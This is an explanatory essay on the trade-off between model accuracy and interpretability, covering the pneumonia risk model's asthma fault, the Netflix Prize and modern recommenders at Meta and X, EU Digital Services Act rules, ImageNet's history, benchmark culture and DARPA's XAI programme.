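On pneumonia, the model with pairwise terms narrowly beat both black boxes. In pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, it ranked about 14 more per 1,000 correctly than logistic regression did. Most of that gain came from the shapes of the curves. When the researchers gave the model the age bands and other ranges doctors had drawn up for logistic regression, its AUC fell by about 0.01. The table doesn't include a neural network, but Caruana later described the additive model as equal to the best neural networks from the 1990s.

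### Removing a term, and finding others like it

The new model also assigned lower risk to patients with asthma, but this time the pattern was visible on a graph. An editor can delete the asthma term, which sets its score to zero for everyone, or redraw it so that asthma adds to the risk. Deleting it leaves the rest of the model usable because the software centres every term to average zero over the training patients, so the baseline still reflects the overall death rate.

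In other graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to protect patients, and Caruana later added heart disease to the list. The team had not known about these patterns in the 1990s because the rule-learning program had not found them. Caruana believes the old network had learned them too. Nobody can confirm that without examining the network, but the patterns are good evidence that the team was right to worry about faults other than asthma.

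The graphs also revealed a fault in the data. Risk appeared not to vary for heart rates between 40 and 120, and the researchers then found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The database had coded all normal and missing values as zero. The documentation would have revealed this fault just as well as a readable model, since a note under a table in the 1997 paper describes the coding.

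### When a hidden fault outweighs better accuracy

The team had to weigh a measured gain in accuracy against faults it couldn't see. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a black box would prevent 20 more deaths than a readable model, but might contain a fault that sends 500 asthma patients home, where their risk of dying is 5 percentage points higher than in hospital. The fault would then cause 25 deaths. If the probability of the fault is q, the expected harm is 25q deaths, so on these numbers a hospital should choose the black box unless q is above 80%.

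The answer changes quickly with the inputs:

| Extra deaths the black box prevents | Patients the fault sends home | Added risk at home | Deaths from the fault | Black box is worse if the fault is more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 5 points | 25 | 80% |
| 5 | 500 | 5 points | 25 | 20% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 5 points | 50 | 40% |
| 20 | 500 | 2 points | 10 | never worse |

The second row is probably closest to the Pittsburgh case, since the network's lead on the larger dataset was small. But the probability of a fault is hard to estimate, and a test set doesn't help, because the asthma patients in it had received the same intensive care as those in the training set. A model that predicted low risk for them therefore scored better.

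In a 2024 interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana said that every model trained on medical data has learned about half a dozen things that are wrong for its intended use. If so, the black box almost certainly has faults, and only their size is uncertain. If being sent home adds 5 percentage points of risk for a patient who needed a hospital bed, the black box becomes the worse choice once its faults cause more than 400 such patients to be sent home.

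The table is also based on the assumption that doctors always find the fault in the readable model. If they would miss it one time in four, reading the model prevents at most 18.75 of the 25 deaths, and the black box is better even when the fault is certain. A hospital with good records could also limit the harm from the black box. If it followed up everyone it sent home and withdrew the model after the first 200 asthma patients, the expected deaths from the fault would be at most 10.

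### What an editor can get wrong

Even people with no medical training could easily question the asthma rule, but other terms in the pneumonia model are harder to judge. Its age curve jumps at 67 and 86, then drops above 100. Caruana and colleagues suggested that the jump at 67 might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance. The jump at 86 might mean that doctors treat very old patients differently, or it might be an accident of the training data. *GAM Changer* (2021), which presents software for editing such curves, gives a hypothetical example in which a user smooths the rise between 81 and 87. If doctors do treat patients differently at that age, the smoother curve will hide it.

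*Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes a physician using the software on the pneumonia model. The physician's team removed the effect of asthma but did not make asthma raise the predicted risk. They called this edit conservative because asthma patients might well be in more danger than others. The data include only hospitalized patients, so they can't be used to determine how much more.

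Correlated features cause a different problem. A curve can change when someone adds or removes a related feature and retrains the model, like the vaccination weight in Lipton's flu example. Deleting asthma from the data before training also may not remove the pattern, because the model can recover part of it from correlated features such as wheezing or chronic lung disease. Caruana advises keeping variables like asthma in the data and editing the trained model. The editing software lists correlated features, but the user still has to decide what to do about them.

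Pairwise terms and large size also make these models harder to read. *BAM* (2026) notes that the surface for a pair of features can have a complicated shape that is hard to interpret intuitively, and proposes limiting each surface to an ellipse. The readmission model has 4,456 terms, too many to check one by one, so Caruana and colleagues sorted them by how much each added to one patient's risk. For a patient with a 93% predicted chance of readmission, the top of the list showed 40 past hospital stays, 19 of them in the previous year. The sorted list explains one prediction well, but a fault that affects other patients could go unnoticed further down.

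All of these models used tabular data, in which each column has a meaning that a doctor knows. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) claims only that these models can match black boxes on tasks with a moderate number of such features. A chest X-ray has millions of pixels, and a doctor would learn nothing from a graph of risk against the brightness of one pixel, even if the model relied on a shortcut as dangerous as the asthma rule.

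## Recommendation systems since 2006, built for engagement and response time

The Pittsburgh team rejected its most accurate model because nobody could tell what faults it contained. In 2009 Netflix also declined to use the most accurate model available, but only because the gain in accuracy was too small to justify the engineering work.

In 2006 Netflix rented out DVDs by post. Its software, Cinematch, recommended films by predicting how many stars, from one to five, a customer would give each one. That October the company published about 100 million ratings that 480,000 customers had given to 18,000 films, and offered a million dollars to the first team to predict ratings 10% more accurately than Cinematch. More than 50,000 people took part.

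### A million dollars for one number

The contest score was root mean squared error, or RMSE. If a customer gives three films 4, 2 and 5 stars and a model predicted 3.5, 3 and 4, the errors are 0.5, 1 and 1. Their squares are 0.25, 1 and 1, which average 0.75, and the square root of that is about 0.87 stars. Squaring makes large errors count for more. A model that gets two of the films exactly right and misses the third by two stars has a smaller average error (0.67 stars against 0.83) but a higher RMSE, 1.15.

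*Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012) reports that predicting each film's average rating for every user produced an RMSE of about 1.05, that Netflix's Cinematch system scored 0.9525 on the test set, and that the winner needed 0.8572 or less. In July 2009 a team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos reached 0.8567. A rival team matched that score with predictions submitted twenty minutes later. The rules compared scores to only four decimal places, so the earlier entry won.

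Netflix kept the test answers secret, as in DARPA's speech contests, and based the public leaderboard on one half of the hidden ratings and the prize on the other. Like DARPA's score, RMSE did not measure running costs or interpretability. The winning entry blended the predictions of hundreds of models.

Netflix had already taken what it needed from an earlier entry, which won the first annual progress prize. Amatriain reports in *Big & Personal* (2013) that the winning team spent more than 2,000 hours combining 107 algorithms, and that Netflix looked at the two best. One was matrix factorization, which learns a short list of numbers for each customer and each film and predicts a high rating when the two lists match well. The other was a restricted Boltzmann machine, a type of neural network. They scored 0.8914 and 0.8990 separately and 0.88 together, about three quarters of the way from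 Cinematch's score to the eventual winner's.

Even these two algorithms needed work, because the team had built them for 100 million ratings and Netflix had over five billion. The algorithms also could not adapt as customers added more ratings. Netflix put them into production anyway. It later tested some of the new methods in the winning blend and decided that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering effort. Amatriain does not mention interpretability as a reason, and it would not have favoured the two algorithms by much, since the numbers that matrix factorization learns have no labels.

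### From predicted stars to time spent watching

By 2009 Netflix also cared less about predicting star ratings. It had started streaming in 2007, and Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won* quotes a company blog post that explains how streaming differed from DVD rental. People chose DVDs carefully because exchanging one took more than a day, and Netflix got no feedback while they watched. Streaming customers could sample several films in an evening, and Netflix could see which ones they finished.

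*The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) describes the new target as keeping members subscribed, because Netflix earns its money from monthly subscriptions. But few members cancel in any month, and a better algorithm changes that number only slightly. Viewing time is easier to shift and correlates strongly with retention, so Netflix measures both.

It does so with A/B tests, which assign members at random to different versions of the service and compare what they do. Engineers first try many variants of the algorithm on past data. They might have 100 variants rank the catalogue using data up to two days ago, then check how high each placed the videos that members went on to play. This is quick but unreliable, because what members played depended partly on what the old algorithm had shown them. The most promising variants go into a live test, usually five to ten at a time,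 for two to six months.

Netflix needs very large tests to detect small gains in retention. If about half of members stay until the end of a test, it needs roughly two million people in each group to distinguish 50.05% retention from 49.95%. With groups that size, chance alone typically shifts the difference by √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 2,000,000), or 0.05 percentage points, which is half the real difference of 0.1 points.

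Netflix relies on live tests partly because people judge recommendations badly. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt show two lists of titles similar to the political drama *House of Cards*. People often prefer the list that includes the original version of the series, but the other list, which gives more weight to popularity, did better in testing. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt also report that one of them compared two rankings made for his own account and had no idea which was better. If an expert can't judge a recommender from its output, reading its internal calculations is unlikely to help much, and a live test can show which version performs better without either.

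Netflix shows members reasons for its suggestions, such as a row headed "Because You Watched" followed by a title. Amatriain says that explanations build trust. But a separate algorithm selects the facts displayed beside a film that are most likely to help the member decide, such as an Oscar or the film's similarity to something the member has seen. These facts may be true and useful without explaining why the film was ranked where it was.

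### Millions of items in a tenth of a second

A social network has too many posts to run each one through a large model whenever somebody opens the app, so its recommender works in stages. Retrieval makes a rough selection. The software represents the user and every post as lists of numbers, and finds the posts whose numbers are closest to the user's without checking every post. Filtering removes posts the user should not see, such as those in the wrong language or by authors the user has blocked. Ranking then uses a larger model to predict the chance of several actions on each remaining post, such as a like, a comment or a share, and combines these probabilities into one score.

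Meta's retrieval stage cuts millions of photos and videos to thousands in less than 100 milliseconds, according to an engineering post the company published in May 2026. Meta used to run search, filtering and early scoring as separate services, and every transfer of data between them took part of that time. It has now combined all three in one neural network. Engineers wrote some of the network's parts by hand and trained others, but the serving software runs them all the same way. In a test with 80 million items, the new system handled 23.7 times as many requests per second as a conventional one, which left time to apply more complex models to more candidates.

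Time limits also shape advertising. In March 2026 Meta described an ad-ranking model that needs about as much computation per token as a leading language model but has to respond in around 100 milliseconds. It saves time partly by processing a person's history once per request, while older models repeated that work for every candidate ad. Since the model's launch on Instagram in late 2025, conversions (purchases and other actions that advertisers want) have risen by 3% among the users it targets, and the click-through rate by 5%. Both posts report speed, cost and engagement, but neither discusses whether anyone can follow the models' reasoning.

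Netflix is also scaling up its recommendation models. In *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders*, Xu, Hsiao and Bhattacharya (2026) train a network to predict what comes next in a member's history, much as a language model does with text. They enlarged the network's core from 2 million to 1 billion parameters and scored it by mean reciprocal rank. If the title the member chose next was fourth on the model's list, the model gets 1/4, and the metric averages these scores over many cases.

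The benefit of increasing model size varied by task. Xu and colleagues fitted the scores to the curve P(N) = P₀ − (N/N₀)⁻ᵃ, where N is the number of parameters, N₀ and a determine how fast the score improves, and P₀ is the ceiling it approaches. The best model was already close to its ceiling of 0.604 for short-term choices, but a larger model still had room to improve on long-term taste, where the ceiling was only 0.311.

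Saving time can also reduce accuracy. Many services compute recommendations in advance and store them, but a member may have already watched the top title by the time they return. When the stored results were a day old, the score for short-term choices fell by 31%, while the score for long-term taste hardly changed. Xu and colleagues trained the model on several future choices, halving a choice's weight for every hour further ahead it was. This raised all three scores by 22% to 28% when results were two days old, but made predictions of short-term choices worse when results were fresh.

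They then ran the large model for a week on real requests from a million users, without changing what those users saw. It scored 22.5% higher than the small one on long-term taste, 11.3% higher on short-term choices and 28.1% higher on titles new to the model. They had also changed the training method and the handling of new titles, so size accounts for only part of the gain. In another Netflix project, engineers wrote out members' histories as text and adapted a language model to rank titles. *GenRec* (2026) reports that this model beat the long-standing production ranker on both short-term and long-term measures in live use, while using far fewer explicit input signals.

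### What a wrong recommendation costs

According to Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, a typical Netflix member looks at 10 to 20 titles and loses interest after 60 to 90 seconds. If the member looks at 15 and plays one, the other 14 recommendations have failed, each wasting a few seconds. The member notices at once, and Netflix has a record of every title it showed that nobody played. Errors are therefore minor, frequent and quick to measure. Netflix can even give randomly chosen members a worse algorithm for six months, and it mainly risks some cancelled subscriptions. The Pittsburgh researchers could not have run a similar experiment by sending home a random half of their asthma patients, because some might have died.

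Putting performance first makes sense in these conditions because a hidden fault in the model either affects what people watch, which a large enough test will probably detect, or does little harm.

That argument is weaker for a social media feed, where the harm may not show up in the figures the company tracks. An angry reply counts as engagement, so an A/B test that measures replies would record it as a success. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, cite a randomized experiment on X, formerly Twitter, in which ranking by engagement amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile to opposing groups. They also cite Twitter's own study of seven countries, in six of which its algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the left. Individual users can't see such effects because each sees only one feed.

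### More of X's code in public, less of it readable

Twitter published much of the code behind its "For You" feed in March 2023. As *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) explains, a neural network took in several thousand facts about the user, the author and the post, and predicted the probability of each possible response. The software then multiplied each probability by a weight and added up the results:

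score = Σ weight × P(action)

Twitter's published ranking weights gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like, and a reply that the post's author engaged with 150 times. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, pointed out that the release left out the trained network and its data. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted that platforms change such weights often, so a published list soon goes out of date. Still, some of the company's choices were easy to see in the code, which multiplied the scores of authors with a blue checkmark, which anyone could buy, by four for their followers and by two for everyone else.

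X updated the code in 2025. Bekavac and Mayer traced each decision behind the finished timeline back through some 615,000 lines and found 13 places where the working code depended on something X had not published. For example, all 30 ranking weights had a default value of zero, and the release did not include the real values. X's language model, Grok, could now label posts as spam or "slop", but the release did not define either term. The explicit boosts for the blue checkmark no longer ran. The checkmark was instead an input to the ranking model, and an outsider could not tell whether it raised or lowered a post's score, or by how much.

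In January 2026 X released a rewritten system with a ranking model based on Grok. X (2026) states in the README that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A hand-engineered feature is an input that a programmer designed, such as a count of how often the user has liked an author's posts in the past month. The new model instead learns from the sequence of posts the user has liked, replied to and shared.

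At first, the release was less detailed than its predecessor in one important respect, because X withheld the weights, citing security. According to PPC Land (2026), it also lacked the advertising code that X's owner, Elon Musk, had promised. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the code "redacted" and said that decisions were moving into networks that even X's engineers could not understand. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann argued that political preferences no longer needed to appear in the source code, since the model could learn from engagement data that anger holds people's attention.

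In May X also published code for placing ads and a small trained version of the ranking model that outsiders can run. In August it published the weights, including the weight for a reply, which had fallen from 13.5 to 5. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that traces the later code with the help of AI, lists the weights as 0.5 for a like and −234 for a report.

Anyone can now work through the final step. Suppose the model gives one post a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.01% chance of a report. Leaving other actions aside, its score is 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.023, or about 0.077. A second post with a 4% chance of a like, a 3% chance of a reply and the same chance of a report scores 0.147 and ranks above the first. If its chance of a report rises to 0.05%, its score drops to 0.053 and it ranks below the first. The weights don't explain why the model expected more replies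 to the second post.

Many hand-written rules also remain. JOPR found that the software multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow the account. It also reduces the scores of repeated posts by one author, to 62.5% for the second, 43.75% for the third and eventually 25%. For original posts between people who follow each other, the reply weight rises from 5 to 20. These rules don't strictly contradict the README, in which X claims to have removed all the designed features but only most of the heuristics. They show that X still sets some of its priorities by hand, and these rules are the easiest parts of the system for an outsider to check.

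X has therefore disclosed more since 2023, but more of its ranking now depends on a model that people cannot read. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the published code.

### What EU law asks of a recommender

X published its code voluntarily, but Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. Article 38 requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one recommendation option, such as a feed in date order, that does not use profiling (predicting what someone will like from their personal data). Neither article requires an interpretable model, and a company can describe the main parameters of a black box in plain language.

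Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks their services create, including risks to elections, public health and children. They list the design of recommender systems as a factor in those risks. A platform could accurately disclose that it favours posts likely to attract replies and still break these rules if it did nothing about the hostility this encouraged.

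In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches. Two were disclosure failures, involving X's public archive of advertisements and researchers' access to its data. The third was the design of the blue checkmark, which the Commission considered deceptive because it suggests that X has verified an account whose owner has only paid for a subscription. Bekavac and Mayer note that the decision did not concern ranking, so the fine did not settle whether X's recommendations cause harm. The Commission has separately opened a formal investigation into risks from the use of Grok in the EU.

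Article 40 gives approved researchers access to unpublished data they need to study systemic risks. It neither mentions source code nor rules it out. Bekavac and Mayer propose using this access to find out how much the checkmark affects ranking. X could use its model to score matched posts with the checkmark on and then off, and give researchers both sets of scores, so they could measure the effect without being able to read the model.

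## Image classification and research culture in the 2010s

Within a few years, the winning entry in a 2012 image recognition contest had changed the methods of most AI researchers, whereas Netflix never put the winning entry of its own contest into service.

The contest was the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, which ran every year from 2010 to 2017. ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million photographs from the web, sorted by paid online workers into more than 20,000 categories. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues describe the goal as working out what a photograph shows, for use in image search and automatic labelling. Mistakes in those uses do very little harm.

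Teams received about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. For the test, the organisers collected new photographs and withheld their labels. The main earlier contest, PASCAL VOC, had 20 categories and fewer than 20,000 photographs in 2010.

Each photograph had one official label, even if it showed several things, so a program could make five guesses. Top-5 error is the share of photographs for which none of the five matches the label. Random guessing gives an error of 99.5%. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) show in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that this scoring can produce odd results. If the label is "miniature schnauzer", a program that guesses that breed along with a tiger, a pirate, a shovel and a fan is counted as correct, while one that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign is counted as wrong, even if the photograph shows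 a dog sitting in a street.

### The 2012 result

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the 2012 ImageNet competition with a neural network later known as AlexNet. Its top-5 error was 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, a team from Tokyo. The winners also entered a version trained on extra photographs, and its error of 15.3% is the figure people usually quote. Even without the extra training, AlexNet got about 9,800 more of the 100,000 test photographs right than the runner-up did. In a test that large, chance could explain a gap of only a few tenths of a percentage point.

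| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | Hand-designed features |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | Hand-designed features |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | Deep neural network |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | Deep neural network |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | Deep neural network |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | Deep neural network |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | Deep neural network |

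The systems that competed with AlexNet used features that people had designed. A popular one, SIFT, divides a small patch of the photograph into 16 cells and measures how strongly the brightness in each cell changes in each of eight directions, which turns the patch into 128 numbers. A second step, the Fisher vector, compares all the patches in a photograph with typical patches from the training set. A linear classifier then multiplies each number in the result by a weight and adds up the products.

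AlexNet learned its own features from the raw colour values of the pixels. It was a convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Suppose a row of pixels has brightness 10, 10, 90 and 90, and a filter has the weights −1 and +1. Applying the filter to each neighbouring pair gives 0, 80 and 0, so the filter responds only at the edge between dark and light. Later layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier ones and can respond to more complex patterns. Software, rather than people, set all 60 million weights, repeatedly adjusting them during training to reduce the error between the network's outputs and the correct labels.

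Convolutional networks dated from the 1980s, but training one this large took an enormous amount of arithmetic. The team used two graphics processors, video-game chips that carry out thousands of similar calculations at once, and training still took five or six days. The team also used a new technique called dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. This makes the network less likely to memorise its training photographs, because no unit can rely on particular others.

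### What people could inspect before and after

An engineer could explain the purpose of every stage in the older systems. SIFT, for example, measures changes in brightness so that the system can still recognize a horse in the shade. The linear classifier also had what Lipton calls algorithmic transparency.

Explaining why such a system labelled a particular photograph "horse" was much harder. If the system describes each patch with 64 numbers (engineers usually compressed the original 128) and compares them with 256 typical patches, recording an average and a spread for each, the Fisher vector has 2 × 64 × 256 = 32,768 entries. Each entry has a definition, but no person could work through them all or say what most had to do with horses. People therefore understood the system's design but mostly couldn't follow its answers. With the system that replaced it in 2012, they still mostly couldn't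 follow the answers, and they no longer designed the features.

Researchers could still inspect parts of AlexNet. Its first layer has 96 filters, which can be printed as small coloured squares, and many are recognisable as edges or blobs of colour. But these filters contain only about 35,000 of the network's 60 million weights. To study the deeper layers, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus of New York University developed a way to show which patterns in a photograph had activated a given unit. The resulting pictures exposed weaknesses in AlexNet's early layers, which Zeiler and Fergus fixed partly by using smaller filters. Zeiler's company, Clarifai, used the method to choose the designs of the networks that won the ImageNet contest in 2013. The contest did not score interpretability, so research on it could help a team win only by lowering the error rate.

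### Where researchers and money went

The contest drew 24 teams in 2013, more than in its first three years combined, and most used deep convolutional networks. A group at Oxford had come third in 2012 with hand-designed features and an error of 27.0%. In 2014 it entered a deep network and cut its error to 7.3%. *Academic competitions* (2023) credits the contest with speeding up and testing such methods, but not with producing them.

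Companies also invested quickly in deep networks. In March 2013 Google bought a small firm that Hinton had founded with Krizhevsky and Sutskever, and all three joined Google. That December Facebook hired Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, to run a new AI laboratory. The graphics chip maker Nvidia released a software library for deep networks in 2014, and by 2015 Google was using a chip it had designed for such networks.

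Company involvement in research conferences was fairly steady before 2012 and then rose sharply, especially in AI. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), Abeba Birhane's doctoral thesis, cites a study by Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed that links the rise to ImageNet. The timing fits, but it doesn't show how much of the rise came from the contest rather than from cheaper computing or the growth of technology companies. AlexNet needed only two gaming graphics cards, but companies gained a larger advantage later, as researchers found that bigger networks and more data kept lowering the error.

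### What influential papers praised

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues examined what researchers presented as good about their own work. They took the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each and marked every quality the researchers presented as desirable, annotating more than 3,500 sentences.

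Performance, including accuracy and record scores, appeared as a value in 96% of the papers, and efficiency in 84%. Efficiency usually meant being able to train a larger model or use more data. Needing few resources appeared as a value in only 15% of the papers that included efficiency.

Interpretability was rare. In a side experiment, Birhane and colleagues trained software to recognise each value that had at least 20 example sentences. These values included simplicity, robustness and privacy but not interpretability, which suggests that fewer than 20 of the 3,500 sentences praised it. They also included "understanding (for researchers)", which covered questions such as why a popular training technique works. Answers to such questions can matter a great deal to scientists without helping anyone affected by a model's decision.

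Most papers (68%) did not mention any societal need the work might serve. Only one discussed possible harms, and one more mentioned them in passing, although the sample included work on face-swapping and identifying people in images. From 2008–09 to 2018–19, the share of papers with at least one author from a company rose from 24% to 55%, and the share with at least one from a large technology company rose from 13% to 47%.

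These percentages describe influential papers, not the whole field, because the team chose the most cited ones. The labels also involved judgement. Two people annotated 40% of the papers and agreed on 87% of their decisions about sentences. But most sentences express only a few of the 75 possible values, so two people would often agree by chance. Corrected for this, agreement was 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is usually considered moderate. The annotators agreed much more closely about which values were most common.

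A deeper limitation is that the study counted mentions. Almost any engineering paper will say that its method works well, so the 96% doesn't show that researchers sacrificed other qualities for performance. The near absence of interpretability and possible harms is more informative, since a single sentence about either would have counted.

### The benchmark lottery

Researchers who praise performance in their papers usually mean performance on a particular benchmark. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues argue in *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) that the choice of benchmark partly decides which methods look best. Suppose model A scores 90, 70 and 70 on three tasks, and model B scores 75, 80 and 78. B has the higher average, 77.7 against 76.7. Without the third task, A would have the higher average, 80 against 77.5.

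To see how much the choice of tasks affects rankings, Dehghani and colleagues took the scores of about 55 language models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight tasks, and recalculated the rankings using fewer tasks. The 70 possible selections of four tasks produced six different winners and nearly 60 different orderings of the top three.

An early win can also reinforce itself. Other researchers adopt the winning method and tune it, so its scores rise further. Chips and software that suit the method improve as well. A rival method that might have done equally well with the same effort never receives that effort. Some of the gap between neural networks and more readable models could have arisen in this way, but nobody can measure how much, because there is no way to test what would have happened in the 2010s if researchers had divided their effort differently.

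The argument applies less well to the ImageNet contest itself because, as Hardt noted, image classifiers usually rank in the same order on other sets of photographs. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a study in which researchers trained six well-known designs from scratch on ImageNot, a deliberately different dataset. The designs improved on one another by amounts similar to those on ImageNet, so AlexNet's win did not depend on which photographs the organisers chose. Rankings are less stable when the tasks vary more. Dehghani and colleagues found disagreements like those on SuperGLUE across 19 visual tasks that included satellite images and medical scans as well as ordinary photographs.

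Researchers also worked with a small number of datasets. In 2021, Bernard Koch and three coauthors studied which datasets papers had used between 2015 and 2020. Within most research areas, work became concentrated on fewer datasets over time. Across all areas, more than half of the recorded uses involved datasets from twelve institutions. Some datasets stayed in use long after they had stopped being difficult. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits released in 1998, the best programs now get all but about 13 of the 10,000 test digits right.

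When thousands of researchers share a few datasets, they also share any faults in them.

### The classifier that recognised a photographer's tag

In 2016 Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues in Germany found such a fault in PASCAL VOC while comparing a deep network with an older classifier that used Fisher vectors. The deep network was clearly better on average across the 20 categories, but the two were almost equal on horses, scoring about 82% and 80% on the contest's measure.

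The researchers wanted to know which parts of each photograph had produced the score for "horse". They used a method called layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the model's output and works backwards, dividing the score among the inputs at each step in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the share of the score that unit j has received, and zᵢⱼ is what unit i contributed to unit j. If a unit's share is 8 and two units below it contributed 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2. Repeating this down to the pixels produces a heat map, which is a post hoc explanation of one prediction.

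The heat maps for the deep network highlighted horses and riders, but many of those for the older classifier highlighted a line of text in the bottom left corner that named the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, apparently because one photographer had supplied many of them.

Heat maps can mislead, so the researchers also edited photographs. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, it labelled the car a horse. These edits are stronger evidence than the heat maps because they changed only the suspected cause. Anyone who could run the classifier could have made them, but without the heat maps they would have had little reason to try.

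As with Lipton's orange basketballs, the test set did not reveal the shortcut because it came from the same collection as the training photographs. Suppose 20 of 100 horse pictures in the test set have the tag, and the classifier identifies all 20 of them and 60 of the other 80. Its recall is 80%, but it would be 75% on horse pictures from other sources, which lack the tag. The drop would be much larger if the classifier had learned little else about horses. A larger test set from the same collection would only have given a more precise estimate of the same misleading figure.

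The hand-designed system had learned this shortcut from the data. Engineers understood every stage of the system, but that did not help them notice the shortcut.

In 2011, ImageNet's organisers added a task in which programs also had to draw a box around the object, to test whether a program had learned the object's appearance or only its usual surroundings. A box around a tag in the corner of the image would have counted as an error. AlexNet's team won this task in 2012 with an error rate of 34.2%, against 50.0% for the next best team. But it trained a separate model to draw the boxes, so a correct box did not prove that the label was based on the pixels inside it.

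Looking at heat maps one by one is slow. By 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues had software that sorted all the heat maps for a category into groups, so that a person could check a few from each. For horses, it grouped the pictures by whether the classifier had relied on the tag, the horse and rider, or show-jumping fences.

### ImageNet in 2026

The ImageNet contest dropped its classification task after 2017 because there was little left to measure. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) puts a trained person's error at about 5%, which ResNet beat in 2015. That comparison, which made headlines, depends on the categories. In 2012 the organisers added 90 dog breeds to make the task harder, so some human errors come from not knowing how to tell similar breeds apart, such as standard and giant schnauzers, and have little to do with eyesight.

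Researchers still use ImageNet to compare model designs, and Freiesleben and Zezulka agree with Hardt that its rankings are more trustworthy than its error rates. When another group recreated the test set, following the original procedure as closely as possible, models did about 11% to 14% worse on it, but their ranking stayed the same. The most likely cause is small differences in how the two groups selected photographs. Years of tuning to the old test are a less likely cause, because that should have hurt the newest models most, and they lost the least.

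About a fifth of ImageNet's photographs could reasonably have more than one label. When experts relabelled the test photographs and accepted every correct answer, the gaps between models shrank. Some of the later progress on ImageNet therefore probably came from predicting which of several correct labels the annotators had picked.

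## Does accuracy have to cost interpretability? The dispute since 2016

AI researchers had learned to compete on accuracy in DARPA's speech contests. One result was that the most accurate models were often ones nobody could explain, and by 2015 DARPA was planning a programme to address this. An intelligence analyst, for example, might have to decide whether to act on a neural network's alert without knowing what had triggered it. In August 2016 DARPA invited proposals for the programme, called Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI).

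### A chart without data

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), by DARPA's programme manager David Gunning, showed applicants a chart that researchers have often copied. It plots types of model by prediction accuracy and explainability. Deep learning is at the accurate but unexplainable end, decision trees are at the explainable but less accurate end, and methods such as random forests lie in between. DARPA wanted new methods that would make models more explainable without making them less accurate.

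The chart was not based on measurements. Neither axis has numbers, the slide names no dataset, and the explainability axis is labeled "notional". Gunning and Aha published a version in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* in 2019. They again called it notional and wrote only that there "seems to be an inherent tension" between performance and explainability.

A chart with one point for each method also can't be right for every task. Deep networks easily beat other methods on ImageNet's photographs, but on the pneumonia records Caruana's additive model had a higher AUC than a random forest. DARPA's chart has no separate point for additive models, although Caruana and colleagues had published that result a year earlier.

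DARPA's programme ran from 2017 to 2021. Eleven teams built explainable systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. DARPA had planned to test the systems on shared problems, much as it had tested speech recognition, but instead let the teams work in different fields. Their main evidence came from experiments with about 12,700 people.

The results were mixed, according to a 2021 summary by Gunning's successor, Matt Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*. People preferred systems that gave explanations. But explanations improved people's performance only when a task was hard enough that they needed help, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make them do worse. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong.

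Some teams found that explanation methods could also raise accuracy. One technique compares the parts of an image that led to a network's decision with the evidence the network used in training, and corrects some of its mistakes. It raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on bird species, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dog breeds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. The network was still a black box, so this doesn't show that interpretable models are as accurate as uninterpretable ones. Turek's slides still included the 2016 chart, which was still labelled notional.

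### Explaining one prediction with a linear model

Many post hoc methods treat the model as a sealed box and study how its output changes with its input. One of the best known is LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016. It works as follows:

1. Take the case that needs an explanation, such as a patient whose alarm has sounded.
2. Make many altered copies of the case, changing some of the inputs in each.
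3. Run the black box on every copy and record its outputs.
4. Give more weight to the copies that are most like the original.
5. Fit a simple linear model to the weighted results, and present its coefficients as the explanation.

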